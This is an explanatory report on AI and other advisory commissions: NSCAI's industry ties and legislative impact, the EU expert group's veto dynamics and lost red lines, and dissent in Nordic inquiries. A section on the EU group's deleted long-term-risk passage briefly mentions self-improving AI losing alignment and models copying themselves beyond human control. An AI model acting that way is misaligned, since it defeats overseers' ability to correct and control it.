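There was no comparable commission without executives, which would have been the best test of how much the executives mattered. The best evidence on whether financial ties change advice comes from a different field, where committees vote on hundreds of similar questions.

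### What the drug committees show

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts whether to approve particular drugs. Many of these experts have consulted for drug companies, received research money from them or owned their shares. Researchers can compare how members with and without such ties voted on the same drug.

Peter Lurie and colleagues studied 221 meetings held between 2001 and 2004 for *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006). At least one voter disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings, and 28 percent of all members and voting consultants had one. Only 1 percent of members stepped aside. Excluding the conflicted voters would usually have reduced support for the drug slightly, but it would not have changed the majority at any meeting.

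Genevieve Pham-Kanter examined a much larger set of votes in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014): 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. She separated members with ties only to the company seeking approval (the sponsor) from members who also had ties to its competitors.

Her results are odds ratios. A member's odds are the chance of voting for the sponsor divided by the chance of voting against, so an odds ratio of 1.49 means odds about 50% higher than those of a member with no ties. The last column shows what each ratio means for a drug on which a member with no ties is equally likely to vote either way.

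| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

Pham-Kanter found no clear bias among members tied to several competing companies, because the result for them could easily be due to chance. One possible explanation is that a member who works for three rivals gains little by helping any one of them. Such members may also be the experts most in demand, who can risk displeasing a client.

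The two studies are compatible. Suppose three members of a twelve-person committee have ties only to the drug's sponsor, and each has a 60 percent chance of voting for the drug instead of 50 percent. Together they add an average of 0.3 votes for it, which would rarely change the majority.

Part of the apparent bias may be a selection effect. A company is likely to invite scientists who already like its drug to join its advisory board, and they might have voted for the drug without the money. The studies also measure how members voted, not whether they were right, and a member with ties to the sponsor could know the drug better than any other member.

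The reassuring result does not apply well to Schmidt, who had money in many technology companies. An FDA committee judges one company's product, so ties to competing companies give a member opposing interests. NSCAI mostly gave advice that affected a whole industry. Amazon and Oracle were fighting in court over a huge Pentagon cloud contract while Jassy and Catz served together, yet both companies would gain if the Pentagon bought more cloud computing. On a question like that, an investor with stakes in ten AI companies has a larger interest than an investor with a stake in one, and has no opposing interest to offset it.

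The NSCAI executives also had more at stake than most of the FDA's experts. A professor who loses a consulting contract still has her university salary, but Jassy and Catz ran the companies in question.

### From recommendations to law

Most commissions publish one report at the end. NSCAI's members thought AI was moving too quickly to wait that long, and they wanted to influence each year's budget. They released their first recommendations in March 2020, while Congress was working on spending for the following year. They released a set of 35 in July, another set in October, and the final report in March 2021.

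The first set of recommendations came with an appendix of draft legislation. A congressional office can put a finished clause straight into a bill, but would need weeks to turn a recommendation such as "improve government hiring" into one. The commission had two staff members for legislative affairs, and its final report also included draft executive orders for the president.

The commission also had influential supporters in Congress. Stefanik, who had proposed it, spoke at its first meeting in March 2019. In 2020 she and James Langevin, the Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on emerging threats, sponsored 11 amendments to the annual defence bill based on the commission's first set of recommendations. Most of the amendments were about the AI workforce. At a hearing in September 2020, Langevin told Schmidt that he was an invaluable resource and "we can't lose you" (House Armed Services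 Committee, *Interim Review of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence Effort*, 2021).

At the same hearing, Stefanik recalled telling the commissioners that AI had to transform how the military worked, and said she was pleased that many of their early recommendations addressed this. The commission may therefore have succeeded partly because it recommended what its sponsors in Congress already wanted.

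The number of NSCAI's proposals that became law depends on how they are counted. The 11 amendments were provisions in the House's version of the bill, and Congress can change or remove provisions before a bill becomes law. NSCAI says only that Congress adopted "a number of" its recommendations in the defence act for 2021. In September 2021 the commission claimed on Twitter that it had inspired hundreds of bills, but most bills in Congress never pass.

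Three of the March 2020 recommendations show how much the counting method matters:

- **The Pentagon's AI centre.** The commissioners wanted its director to report to the secretary of defense. The 2021 act made the director report to the deputy secretary.
- **A committee on emerging technology.** They wanted senior defence and intelligence officials to lead it together. The act allowed the Pentagon to set up such a committee but did not require it, and left out the intelligence officials.
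- **Shared computing for researchers.** They wanted a task force and a pilot programme. The act created the task force, and the pilot began in 2024 under a later executive order.

NSCAI succeeded in three cases out of three if any law that moves in the recommended direction counts, but in none if the act must contain everything the commissioners asked for. Any figure for its success should therefore come with the counting rule used.

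The largest request in the commission's final report was for spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. President Biden requested $1.7 billion for 2022, according to Winters, and federal spending has never come close to the path the commission proposed. Congress also never created the academy for government technologists. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 did give chip manufacturers about $39 billion in subsidies and a tax credit. The commission had recommended both, but so had many others, including the chip industry. Tech Transparency Project, the campaign group that investigated Schmidt's Chinese investments, argues in *Eric Schmidt's Influence Machine Scored with the CHIPS Act* that he helped shape the law and that his investments could benefit from it.

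The commissioners kept working after they delivered their final report. Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report* describes their plan to get specific proposals into the next defence act. In October 2021 Schmidt founded a private successor, the Special Competitive Studies Project, with Bajraktari as chief executive. It hired at least a dozen of the commission's staff and took up the same themes. Because it is private, it does not have to hold open meetings or release its records.

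### How the forecasts look in 2026

The commission's best-known forecast was that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade "if current trends do not change". China has not done so, and in June 2026 the Atlantic Council (2026) still described the United States' task as keeping its lead.

That does not disprove the forecast, which runs until 2031 and applied only if the United States did not change course. The United States did change course in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. NSCAI had recommended tighter controls on the equipment. Supporters can credit the policy if China never takes the lead, and they can say the forecast was correct if it does. The warning that the US military could lose its technical advantage within a decade is just as hard to test.

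The commissioners had better grounds for their warnings about cyberattacks. They wrote in 2021 that the few AI-enabled attacks seen so far were "the tip of the iceberg", and that human defenders would not keep up without using AI. By late 2026 criminals and foreign governments were using AI agents to break into computer systems, and the Atlantic Council singled out cybersecurity as an area where recent models had made the risks more serious.

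Making the military "AI-ready by 2025" was a goal rather than a forecast, so missing it would not show that the commissioners had misjudged the technology.

None of these forecasts shows that the executives knew something the other members didn't. The commission published its views as a group, so nobody can compare what Moore expected with what Work expected. Several of the forecasts also supported the case for more spending, which makes it more important to know who proposed them.

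### Later bodies with technology executives

In April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed a 22-member board on AI safety and security. Ten members ran technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Google's parent company. Unlike NSCAI, the board included the heads of two civil rights organisations and of the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for digital rights. It had no trade unionist. In November 2024 the department worked with the board to publish voluntary guidance on using AI in power grids, water systems and other essential services. Two months later the new administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, too early for anyone to learn much about how the board's broader membership affected its advice.

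Most of President Biden's appointees to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology were academic researchers. In March 2026 President Trump named 13 members, nearly all of them technology executives, founders or investors. They include Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Safra Catz, who had served on NSCAI. The exception, the physicist John Martinis, also co-founded a quantum computing company.

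Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD served on the Homeland Security board and now sit on the President's council. Their companies compete in AI chips, but both have lost sales to the export controls on China, and neither executive has a commercial reason to defend those controls to the President.

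## Experts and interest groups writing one text: the EU expert group on AI

The European Commission set up its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) in June 2018, a few weeks before Congress created NSCAI. It gave seats to groups that NSCAI left out, such as trade unions, consumer organisations and digital rights campaigners, alongside companies and academics. The 52 members had to write two documents together in their first year: ethics guidelines for people who build or use AI, and recommendations to governments on policy and investment. Members with opposed interests can test each other's arguments on a mixed commission like this, but they also have to agree on the wording.

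### What a veto does to a text

Suppose a commission of five must write one sentence about face recognition. The sentence's strength can be anything from 0 (no sentence) to 10 (a call for a complete ban). The members want strengths of 1, 4, 6, 7 and 9, and each likes a sentence less the further it is from her preferred strength. If they vote, they will settle on 6, because a majority prefers 6 to anything weaker and to anything stronger.

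Suppose any member can block the sentence, and the commission then leaves it out. The member who wants a strength of 1 will accept at most 2, which is as far from her wish as silence (0). The member who wants 9 could block that weak sentence, but she would like silence even less. The veto therefore mostly helps members who would be content with silence.

Extra seats do little to change this. If four campaigners who all want 10 join the commission, a vote would produce 9 instead of 6, but with vetoes the limit is still 2.

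Members can also weaken or remove a sentence for better reasons than a veto. In a compromise on values, a campaigner might accept mild wording on face recognition in return for strong wording on consumer rights. In a correction, one member shows that a sentence is wrong and its author agrees. After a veto, the author still believes the sentence and has received nothing for losing it. Successive drafts can look the same in all three cases, so a researcher also needs to know what the authors thought afterwards.

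The AI HLEG corrected errors in its first draft, published in December 2018, after receiving more than 500 comments. Nathalie Smuha, the lawyer who coordinated the group for the European Commission, describes the response in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Many commenters complained that the draft confused ethics with law, so a small legal team went through the text. The final version separates three requirements: AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. Commenters also persuaded the group that its guidelines should cover all AI used in Europe and not only AI "made in Europe".

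Members had only an informal veto, since EU expert groups can vote when consensus fails and any member could refuse to sign and write a dissenting opinion instead. Smuha argues that adopting the text by consensus stopped any one stakeholder group from imposing its views on the others. Consensus does stop a group from adding something the others oppose, but it still lets a group keep something out.

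### Who had the 52 seats

Published counts of the members differ, mainly because some include trade associations in industry and because the membership changed. In March 2019 one member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, showed slides at the European Parliament that divided the original 52 into companies, academia and civil society. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted the trade associations with the companies, which brought industry to exactly half the group. Metzinger must have put the three association members in another category, probably civil society.

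When members left, the European Commission replaced them from a reserve list, where possible with people of a similar background. Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, gave the final figures in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (Breton, 2022).

| Count | Industry | Academia | Civil society and public bodies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
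| At the start, Metzinger's slides | 23 | 19 | 10 | 52 |
| At the start, with trade associations as industry | 26 | 26 in these two columns together | | 52 |
| At the end, Breton | 23 | 17 | 10 (6 and 4) | 50 |

The official capacities of the members give another picture. According to Palladino, in *The role of the epistemic communities in the 'constitutionalization' of the Internet*, the group began with:

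- 19 people in a personal capacity (type A)
- one representative of a common interest, that of small digital businesses (type B)
- 30 representatives of organisations, including companies, universities, unions and campaign groups (type C)
- two representatives of public bodies, the EU's fundamental rights agency and its Economic and Social Committee (type E).

The 19 members who served in a personal capacity were not the same people as the 19 academics. Metzinger, the member who complained most about interest groups, was a professor at Mainz, but he represented the European University Association, according to Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*. Under the EU's labels, he was therefore speaking for an organisation.

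Breton explained that the European Commission wanted a broad group because the two documents covered research, business, law, data protection and the effects of AI on society. It needed a fair number of companies to cover different sizes and sectors. This is a good reason to appoint companies, but it does not explain the gaps elsewhere. Ursula Pachl, a member from the European consumer organisation BEUC, told Klöver and Fanta that the group had no academic expert on data protection, although the German software company SAP was in effect represented three times. SAP had its own AI specialist on the group and belonged to a trade association with a seat, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board.

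If every member has a veto, the number of company seats should matter less than these complaints suggest, since one seat is enough to block a sentence. But members also had to consider what would happen if consensus failed. In a simple majority vote, any 26 of the 52 members could have blocked a proposal by voting together, and the consumer and rights groups had too few members to do this by themselves.

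The group's large size and short deadline probably made deletions more likely, because members who cannot settle a dispute in time can always cut the disputed passage. The AI group had nine months to finish the guidelines, as long as another EU expert group with only nine members had for its report. The AI group met in person nine times.

### How the red lines disappeared

The group asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms at the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. After several workshops, they named research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring of the kind found in China, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that operate in disguise.

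A leaked early draft listed "red lines", uses of AI that "should not happen on EU-territory", according to *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, an account of the process by the law firm Freshfields. In its first official draft, published on 18 December 2018, the AI HLEG changed the red lines to "critical concerns". The members wrote that they had not agreed on how serious these concerns were, and asked the public to comment. They also qualified the concerns, writing, for example, that automatic identification could be desirable for detecting fraud and that autonomous weapons could reduce collateral damage in war.

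The final guidelines came out on 8 April 2019. They still mentioned critical concerns, but in very general terms, as Gry Hasselbalch, another member, acknowledged in *A human centric approach to AI*. The terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" no longer appeared.

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the many industry representatives had pushed for this. Pachl named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association whose members include Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

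The drafts confirm that the wording became weaker, and at what stage, but not who was responsible. The evidence for that comes from two members who lost the argument, and the group did not publish transcripts that could confirm or refute their account. It is plausible, since companies that might sell face recognition would have been content for the text not to mention it.

The final text treats some rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, so Metzinger went too far when he said it contained no non-negotiable principles. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the use of an AI system "should not proceed in that form". But the guidelines don't specify which systems this rules out, so a company can easily sign a commitment to human dignity without anyone having to decide whether its own product violates it.

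One of the red lines, a ban on scoring individuals with AI on a mass scale, returned less than three months later in the group's June 2019 recommendations to governments, which Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl had the joint task of drafting. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, published by ALLAI, an organisation that members of the group had founded, lists the ban first among its highlights. The group also urged governments to refrain from mass surveillance and warned that a pervasive AI surveillance system could be "extremely dangerous", as quoted in VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019).

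So the group had partly postponed its red lines rather than abandoned them. Hasselbalch had argued in April that scoring and autonomous weapons needed regulation, not just ethics guidelines. This makes sense, because the guidelines were voluntary advice to developers, while governments can pass a ban. Even so, Fanny Hidvegi, a member from the digital rights group Access Now, found the new document vague and said it still lacked clear red lines and means of enforcement (Access Now's *EU should ban AI-powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance, say experts*).

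### The passage on long-term risk

The December draft also had a section on dangers that might arise much later, such as AI with conscious experience, AI that makes its own moral judgements, and general AI that repeatedly improves itself without supervision. The AI HLEG wrote that such developments might be very unlikely but could do very great harm, and proposed research to reduce the uncertainty. In a footnote, the group warned that an AI able to build more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had built those values in carefully.

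Metzinger wanted to keep these concerns. According to Klöver and Fanta, two other members, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in the text. No other source reports the threat, but Smuha confirms that members argued about the subject until the last hour of their last meeting. Only a footnote remained of the section, stating that some members saw such systems as examples of long-term risks, while "many others consider this unrealistic".

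The two people who reportedly forced this deletion were academics, so industry capture alone does not explain it. Smuha adds that members often did not divide by stakeholder group on the most disputed points. Her other example is beneficence, the principle that AI should do good, which was one of five principles in the December draft but is not among the four in the final guidelines.

Floridi had recently been willing to serve on Google's ethics board, which could be evidence of capture but would not explain Dignum's position. She co-founded ALLAI, which put the ban on mass scoring at the top of its list, so she seems to have supported strict limits on existing uses of AI while opposing a passage about hypothetical ones. Some AI ethicists hold both views because they think talk of superintelligence distracts people from present harms.

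The veto mechanism can explain both deletions. The members most content to leave out face recognition were probably companies, while those most content to leave out long-term risk included two academics. Two votes out of 52 would rarely decide anything, but few people would have trusted a set of ethics guidelines if two well-known ethicists had publicly quit the group over it.

The passage already described its scenarios as possibly very unlikely, so Dignum and Floridi did not refute it by calling them unrealistic. They and Metzinger disagreed about whether practical guidance should cover unlikely disasters, and Metzinger did not change his mind.

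The EU's legislators later took a view closer to his. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. Its preamble lists their possible risks, including a loss of human control and models that copy themselves or train other models. This makes it harder to describe the deletion of the 2018 passage as the removal of an obvious error, though it doesn't prove that the passage was well judged.

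### The charge of ethics washing

Metzinger called the whole process "ethics washing". In his slides for the European Parliament, he defined this as organising debates about ethics to delay, prevent or replace regulation. By that definition, even excellent guidelines could be ethics washing if their purpose was to avoid regulation.

There is some evidence of delay. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because it feared that the guidelines would be late. This suited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter laws. But the European Commission, not the companies, had chosen to ask for voluntary guidelines first, and Smuha objects that critics blamed the group for its instructions. (Metzinger accused politicians of ethics washing too.)

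The group's second document is evidence against the charge. In June 2019 the members, including those from industry, asked the EU to consider compulsory rules for AI that could significantly affect people's lives. They suggested that such systems should be traceable, open to audit and checked before use. The European Commission proposed a law in April 2021, so if companies had hoped guidelines would replace legislation, they failed. Nobody can know, though, whether the law would have come sooner without the guidelines.

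Bonefeld-Dahl defended the group in DIGITALEUROPE's *AI Ethics guidelines* (2019), on the day the guidelines came out. She called them a breakthrough because such a diverse group had produced them, and praised the plan to let organisations try out a checklist before the group finalised it. The plan was a sensible response to the deadline, since the members had not had time to test the checklist themselves. More than 450 stakeholders later took part in the trial.

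Hasselbalch's defence carries more weight because she did not represent industry. She considered the negotiation a success and found the public story of industry against civil society very simplistic, since both sides had competing interests of their own. But she objected to secrecy in such initiatives about how officials select members and which interests shape the negotiations.

Metzinger admired much of the result. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who had helped him with text that the group did not adopt, quotes him calling the guidelines "a compromise of which I am not proud" but also the best in the world on the subject. Metzinger thought their basis in European law was excellent and their abstract principles at least acceptable. In his view, the group had destroyed only the substance, meaning the long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies. This is roughly what one would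 expect from the veto mechanism, since fewer people have a reason to object to general principles.

Some critics thought the group had been too hard on AI. The Center for Data Innovation (2019), a think tank that favours wider use of data, complained that the December draft's negative tone might discourage students from careers in AI. Its analyst Chivot (2019), in *EU AI Recommendations Err By Doubling Down on Ethics and Ignoring Opportunity*, welcomed many of the June proposals for investment but faulted the emphasis on ethics. These complaints show that the group did not satisfy everyone on the pro-industry side, but not that it struck the right balance, because lobbyists on both sides have reason to complain about any draft that might still change.

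### What the members already agreed on

Palladino offers a different explanation for the final text. He asked whether the members formed an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share values, beliefs about causes, standards of evidence and a policy goal. If they did, they might have agreed on most things before they met, and vetoes would have had less effect on the text.

He first mapped the organisations that members had belonged to. Twenty-nine of the 52 were linked, directly or through others, by shared affiliations such as universities, EU committees and the engineers' association IEEE. Another seven, all from private companies, formed a separate cluster. The remaining 16 had no such link to another member, and more often had ties to civil society groups than the others did. Many of the better-connected members had already written or signed statements of AI principles together.

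Palladino then collected what members had written about AI, finding usable texts for 40 of them, and coded the ideas in it. The most common idea, expressed by 28 members, was that AI has both potential and risks. Twenty-five wanted AI to be "human-centric", 23 mentioned transparency and 22 mentioned human or fundamental rights. He concluded that the group was an epistemic community with a strong commitment to fundamental rights. The members were divided only on regulation. Business members warned against heavy-handed rules, while civil society members wanted new laws.

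This analysis is useful because it does not rely on what people who lost an argument told journalists. It probably explains why 52 people could agree within nine months on seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental wellbeing, and accountability. Most of these were already common in the members' own writing.

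But almost anyone would agree that AI has both potential and risks, so agreement on this is very weak evidence of a shared outlook. Palladino preferred texts from before the group existed but used later ones when he had to, so some members may have picked up the shared vocabulary from the group itself. For some representatives, he also used their organisations' position papers. The red lines belonged to the one subject on which he found a real division. His findings are therefore compatible with Metzinger's account, in which the members agreed on principles but companies resisted turning them into prohibitions.

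In *A Critical Take on the Policy Recommendations of the EU High-Level Expert* (2020), Michael Veale, a legal scholar at University College London, argued that the group's June recommendations had serious defects in how they framed the problem and in the representation and expertise behind them. He also thought they neglected power, including who controls the infrastructure that modern information economies depend on.

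If Veale is right, comparing drafts will miss part of the effect of membership, because drafts don't show which subjects nobody raised. Members might have avoided discussing the power of large technology companies because they expected those companies' representatives to object, or because few of them studied it. Appointing different academics could have addressed the second problem without removing any companies.

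### From the guidelines to the AI Act

In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper setting out plans for possible AI legislation, which kept the group's ideal of trustworthy AI. According to Palladino, the Commission noted that existing law already covered most of the seven requirements, and it proposed new compulsory rules on matters such as training data, record-keeping and human oversight. These rules would apply only to high-risk uses of AI, but developers of other systems could adopt them voluntarily and earn a label.

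Two of the group's ethicists, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, complained in Tagesspiegel Background that officials had prepared the white paper without any direct input from the group, and that members had to read about it in the press. The white paper ignored the group's proposal for 720 university chairs in AI ethics and did not mention autonomous weapons. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the ethicists had been a "fig leaf". The European Commission, by contrast, describes the group's work as central to its approach to AI.

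Both accounts may be accurate, because officials can use a group's ideas without consulting its members again. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh thought the white paper's best proposal was its plan to check AI systems before they go on sale. Eight months earlier, the group had itself suggested checks before use. But the EU has long required manufacturers of medical devices, machinery and other products to show that these products are safe before selling them, so officials could easily have had the idea without the group.

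The AI Act followed the white paper's approach, with strict duties for high-risk systems. It also bans some practices, and these bans can be compared with the red lines Metzinger and Bergmann had proposed.

| Proposed red line | December 2018 draft | AI Act (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Citizen scoring | A concern; people should ideally be able to opt out | Bans social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated harm |
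| Identification by face recognition | A concern unless the law or core values clearly justify it | Bans live use by police in public places, with exceptions |
| AI in disguise | People should know, or be able to check, that they are dealing with AI | Usually requires disclosure but does not ban such systems |
| Autonomous weapons | A concern; support for the European Parliament's call for a common position | Does not apply to military uses |

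The AI Act bans two of the four items on the list, at least in part. It also prohibits several practices that the list did not include, such as AI that manipulates people in harmful ways and, in most cases, AI that infers emotions at work or school.

The group was only partly responsible for this. China's social credit system was already notorious, and many people outside the group wanted to keep anything like it out of Europe. Campaigners and members of the European Parliament fought for limits on face recognition for years after the group closed in July 2020. The Parliament and national governments negotiated the final bans, and could have added them even if the group had never met.

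The group's influence is clearest in the Act's language. The group supplied much of the vocabulary, but officials and legislators had to work out the law. The preamble refers to the 2019 guidelines and lists their seven requirements. Several of these, such as human oversight, robustness and transparency, resemble duties that the Act places on high-risk systems, while environmental wellbeing is left mostly to voluntary codes. Smuha (2021) points out in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* that the proposed Act tried to define "lawful AI", the one component of trustworthy AI that the guidelines had not addressed.

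In May 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted principles similar to the EU group's and also used the term "trustworthy AI". Some experts sat on both groups, and the European Commission was a member of the OECD's group too. People who have already agreed on something are likely to agree on it again, whether or not it is right, so the similarity is weaker evidence that the EU group's framework was sound than Smuha thought.

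General principles also leave the difficult decisions to whoever applies them. Gamerdinger and Willers (2025), in *Solving AI ethics?*, studied the insurance industry, where a new set of experts had to turn the EU's AI ethics principles into practical guidelines. A profession that could claim expertise in both ethics and technology took the lead and thereby strengthened its position in the industry. Members of the AI HLEG were able to agree on fairness partly because they did not have to decide what a fair insurance premium would be.

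## Dissent: who disagrees on the record, and what silence means

Commission members can argue for months and then publish a report that records almost no dissent. The EU's expert group on AI reduced its lengthy dispute over long-term risk to a footnote that named nobody.

A report without dissent is good evidence of agreement only if members who disagreed would probably have said so. Suppose a reader starts out thinking agreement and disagreement are equally likely. If members who disagree publish a dissent 80 percent of the time, a report without one should raise the reader's estimate of the chance of agreement from 50 to 83 percent. If they publish one only 10 percent of the time, the estimate should rise only to 53 percent.

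Agreement is one of several possible reasons for silence, and outsiders can look for evidence of each.

| Possible reason | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The members agree | Compare what they wrote before they joined | Many members of the EU's AI group had already called for "human-centric" AI |
| Nobody appointed the likely dissenters | Compare the members' views with those of informed outsiders | The US AI commission had no opponent of military AI |
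| The mandate leaves out the disputed question | Read the terms of reference | Norwegian politicians narrowed mandates to avoid unwelcome advice |
| The wording is vague | Ask whether both sides could claim the text supports them | The EU group endorsed human dignity without naming systems that violate it |
| The rules leave few people able to dissent | Read the rules | Swedish inquiries with a single investigator |

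### Why opposed interests may agree

For her doctoral research, the political scientist Kira Pronin studied 2,705 Swedish commissions that finished their work between 1990 and 2018. She found that among commissions that already had a broad membership, adding stakeholder representatives made consensus more likely. This might surprise a minister who expects employers, unions and campaigners to dissent more often than a few like-minded officials.

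She explains this with a formal model, which has five steps:

1. The government has a fallback, which is the policy it will adopt if it does not follow the commission.
2. Members pool what they know, which can improve a proposal for all of them. A more varied group has more to pool.
3. Members who like the majority's proposal less than the fallback will dissent.
4. Dissent makes the government less willing to follow the majority.
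5. The majority knows this, so it looks for a text that every member likes at least as much as the fallback.

A commission whose members disagree more can produce a report with less dissent, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose seven people must recommend how strict the rules for delivery drones should be, from 0 to 10. If the government rejects their recommendation, it will impose a 10. Six members want a 3, and the seventh, from a pilots' union, wants a 7. She would dissent from a 3 because it is four points from what she wants, while a 10 is only three points away. The lowest number she would accept is a 4.

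Suppose the government follows a unanimous report 90 percent of the time and a report with one dissent 85 percent of the time. The six then do better by ignoring her. But if two more pilots would join her, and the government follows a report with three dissents only 50 percent of the time, the six do better by conceding a point.

| Report | Chance the government follows it | Average distance from what the six want |
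|---|---|---|
| Strictness 3, one dissent | 85% | 1.05 |
| Strictness 3, three dissents | 50% | 3.5 |
| Strictness 4, no dissent | 90% | 1.6 |

Shared knowledge can also produce agreement without a concession. Suppose the pilots know where rescue helicopters fly low, and this knowledge improves any rule the commission writes by one point for everyone. The pilots would then accept a 3, because the improvement makes up for the extra point of distance.

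The commission might report without dissent because the pilots shared what they knew, which gives the minister a better rule, or because the majority conceded a point, which gives her a compromise. She would care which happened. Pronin's data support the prediction that broad commissions agree more often, but we can't tell from a count of dissents how much of the agreement comes from knowledge and how much from bargaining.

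In Pronin's model, members who could accept the government's fallback have the strongest position. An informal veto in the EU's AI group favoured members who would be content if the text left a subject out. If a government ignores dissent, the majority has no reason to compromise.

Swedish governments appoint an inquiry for every significant legislative initiative, so Pronin's results don't depend on which subjects the government thought suitable for a commission. But ministers still choose the members, and they may invite more interest groups when a deal already looks possible.

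### Fewer dissents, and fewer people to dissent

Pronin, Carl Dahlström and Erik Lundberg also studied 2,087 inquiries that Swedish governments appointed between 1990 and 2016. Over those years the inquiries became much less representative, with fewer politicians and more civil servants, and governments gave them more instructions. Dissent fell sharply as representation fell, which looks like the opposite of Pronin's other result.

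The likely explanation is that Sweden changed the kind of inquiry it uses. Parliamentary commissions, which include all the major parties, once made up about half of all inquiries. Their share was below 20 percent in 1990 and about 3 percent in 2016, according to *The Dramatic Decline of Parliamentary Commissions* (2019), a summary from SNS, the Swedish research institute that published some of the team's work. By 2016, special investigators ran around 90 percent of inquiries.

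*Public inquiries in Sweden and Norway* (Pronin, 2025), a report for the Scottish Parliament, sets out who may dissent. Only commissioners can enter a reservation, the stronger form of dissent, which more often expresses ideological disagreement. Subject specialists who assist an inquiry can attach a dissenting opinion, which more often cites technical reasons. Other experts need permission to attach one. An inquiry led by a special investigator has no commissioners, so nobody can enter a reservation, and the investigator sometimes works with only a secretary. Interest groups may get places in a reference group, but its members are only consultants to the inquiry. A union that once had a commissioner could therefore have no way to record its dissent, even if it disagrees as strongly as before.

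Both Swedish findings can be true at once. Suppose, in another invented example, that in every period broad commissions with more stakeholders have less dissent than other broad commissions, and special investigators' inquiries have dissent least often.

| Kind of inquiry | Chance of dissent | Earlier period | Later period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad commission, fewer stakeholders | 50% | 200 inquiries | 50 inquiries |
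| Broad commission, more stakeholders | 40% | 200 inquiries | 50 inquiries |
| Special investigator | 10% | 600 inquiries | 900 inquiries |
| Total with dissent | | 240 of 1,000 | 135 of 1,000 |

Dissent falls by almost half, even though nobody has become more agreeable. The real decline may have other causes. Dahlström, Lundberg and Pronin suggest that governments both left out potential dissenters and restricted what inquiries could consider, but do not separate the two effects. Their data overlap with those in Pronin's own study, so the two studies are not independent checks on each other.

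The same researchers, Dahlström, Lundberg and Pronin, have drawn different conclusions about the health of the Swedish system. Their study of the 2,087 inquiries concluded that commissions are no longer the places for compromise they were for most of the twentieth century. But in *Catering for Consensus?* they argue that the system still has elements vital to building consensus. In *Conflict-resolvers or tools of electoral struggle?* they add that inquiries kept about the same resources and that governments do not seem to use them as electoral tools.

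Dahlström warns in the SNS summary that disagreements the parties cannot air in an inquiry may now come out during the public consultation or the parliamentary debate, where there is less opportunity to analyse a problem carefully. If so, a minister who appoints a lone investigator gets a report with less dissent but faces more disagreement over the bill.

### Why Norwegian academics dissent less

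*A Hidden Epistocracy on Public Committees?* examined 256 reports that Norwegian public committees issued between 1996 and 2009 and found that academics dissented significantly less than other members.

Academics might keep quiet to look unbiased, but the same wish could lead them to dissent more, since a public objection would show their independence from the committee's politics. *A Hidden Epistocracy* favours another explanation, that academics dissent less because they get their way. Civil servants answer to their superiors and interest groups to their members, while academics are free to change their minds. Academics also argue for a living and know more about the subject. Their silence could then be a sign of influence, and the committee would be a hidden "epistocracy", meaning rule by those who know.

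The explanation is plausible, but the dissent figures alone can't confirm it. An academic would also have little to object to if the minister chose him because he already agreed with her plan, and civil servants told Hesstvedt and Christensen that Norwegian politicians pick some experts for partisan reasons. A researcher could compare the final reports with what the academics published before they joined. If academics win arguments, the reports should be closer to their earlier views than to the other members'. If ministers choose sympathetic academics, the reports should also resemble what the minister wanted from the start.

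This finding is compatible with Pronin's, because adding stakeholder representatives need not increase dissent even if they dissent more than academics do. In the drone example, only pilots ever dissent, yet adding two more pilots ends the dissent.

These results may apply beyond the Nordic countries. Holst and a co-author (2023) compared the Norwegian, German and EU systems and found that all three rely on committees that negotiate to reach agreement. The best-known American commission to record its disagreements worked very differently.

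### A council that did not seek consensus

President George W. Bush created the President's Council on Bioethics in November 2001, with Leon Kass, a physician and ethicist at the University of Chicago, as its chairman. In the executive order, Bush asked the Council to set out competing moral positions in full and said it need not settle on one. Kass preferred this approach because he thought a careful account of opposing positions would produce deeper understanding than a search for agreement.

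Every other national bioethics commission in the United States had tried hard to reach consensus. In *On Bioethics in Public*, published in The New Atlantis, the ethicist Gilbert Meilaender, who served on the Council until 2009, suggests that they found it easier partly because they largely took the goals of medical research for granted and discussed the best means, while the Council debated the goals themselves. He adds that no earlier body was as deeply divided as the Council.

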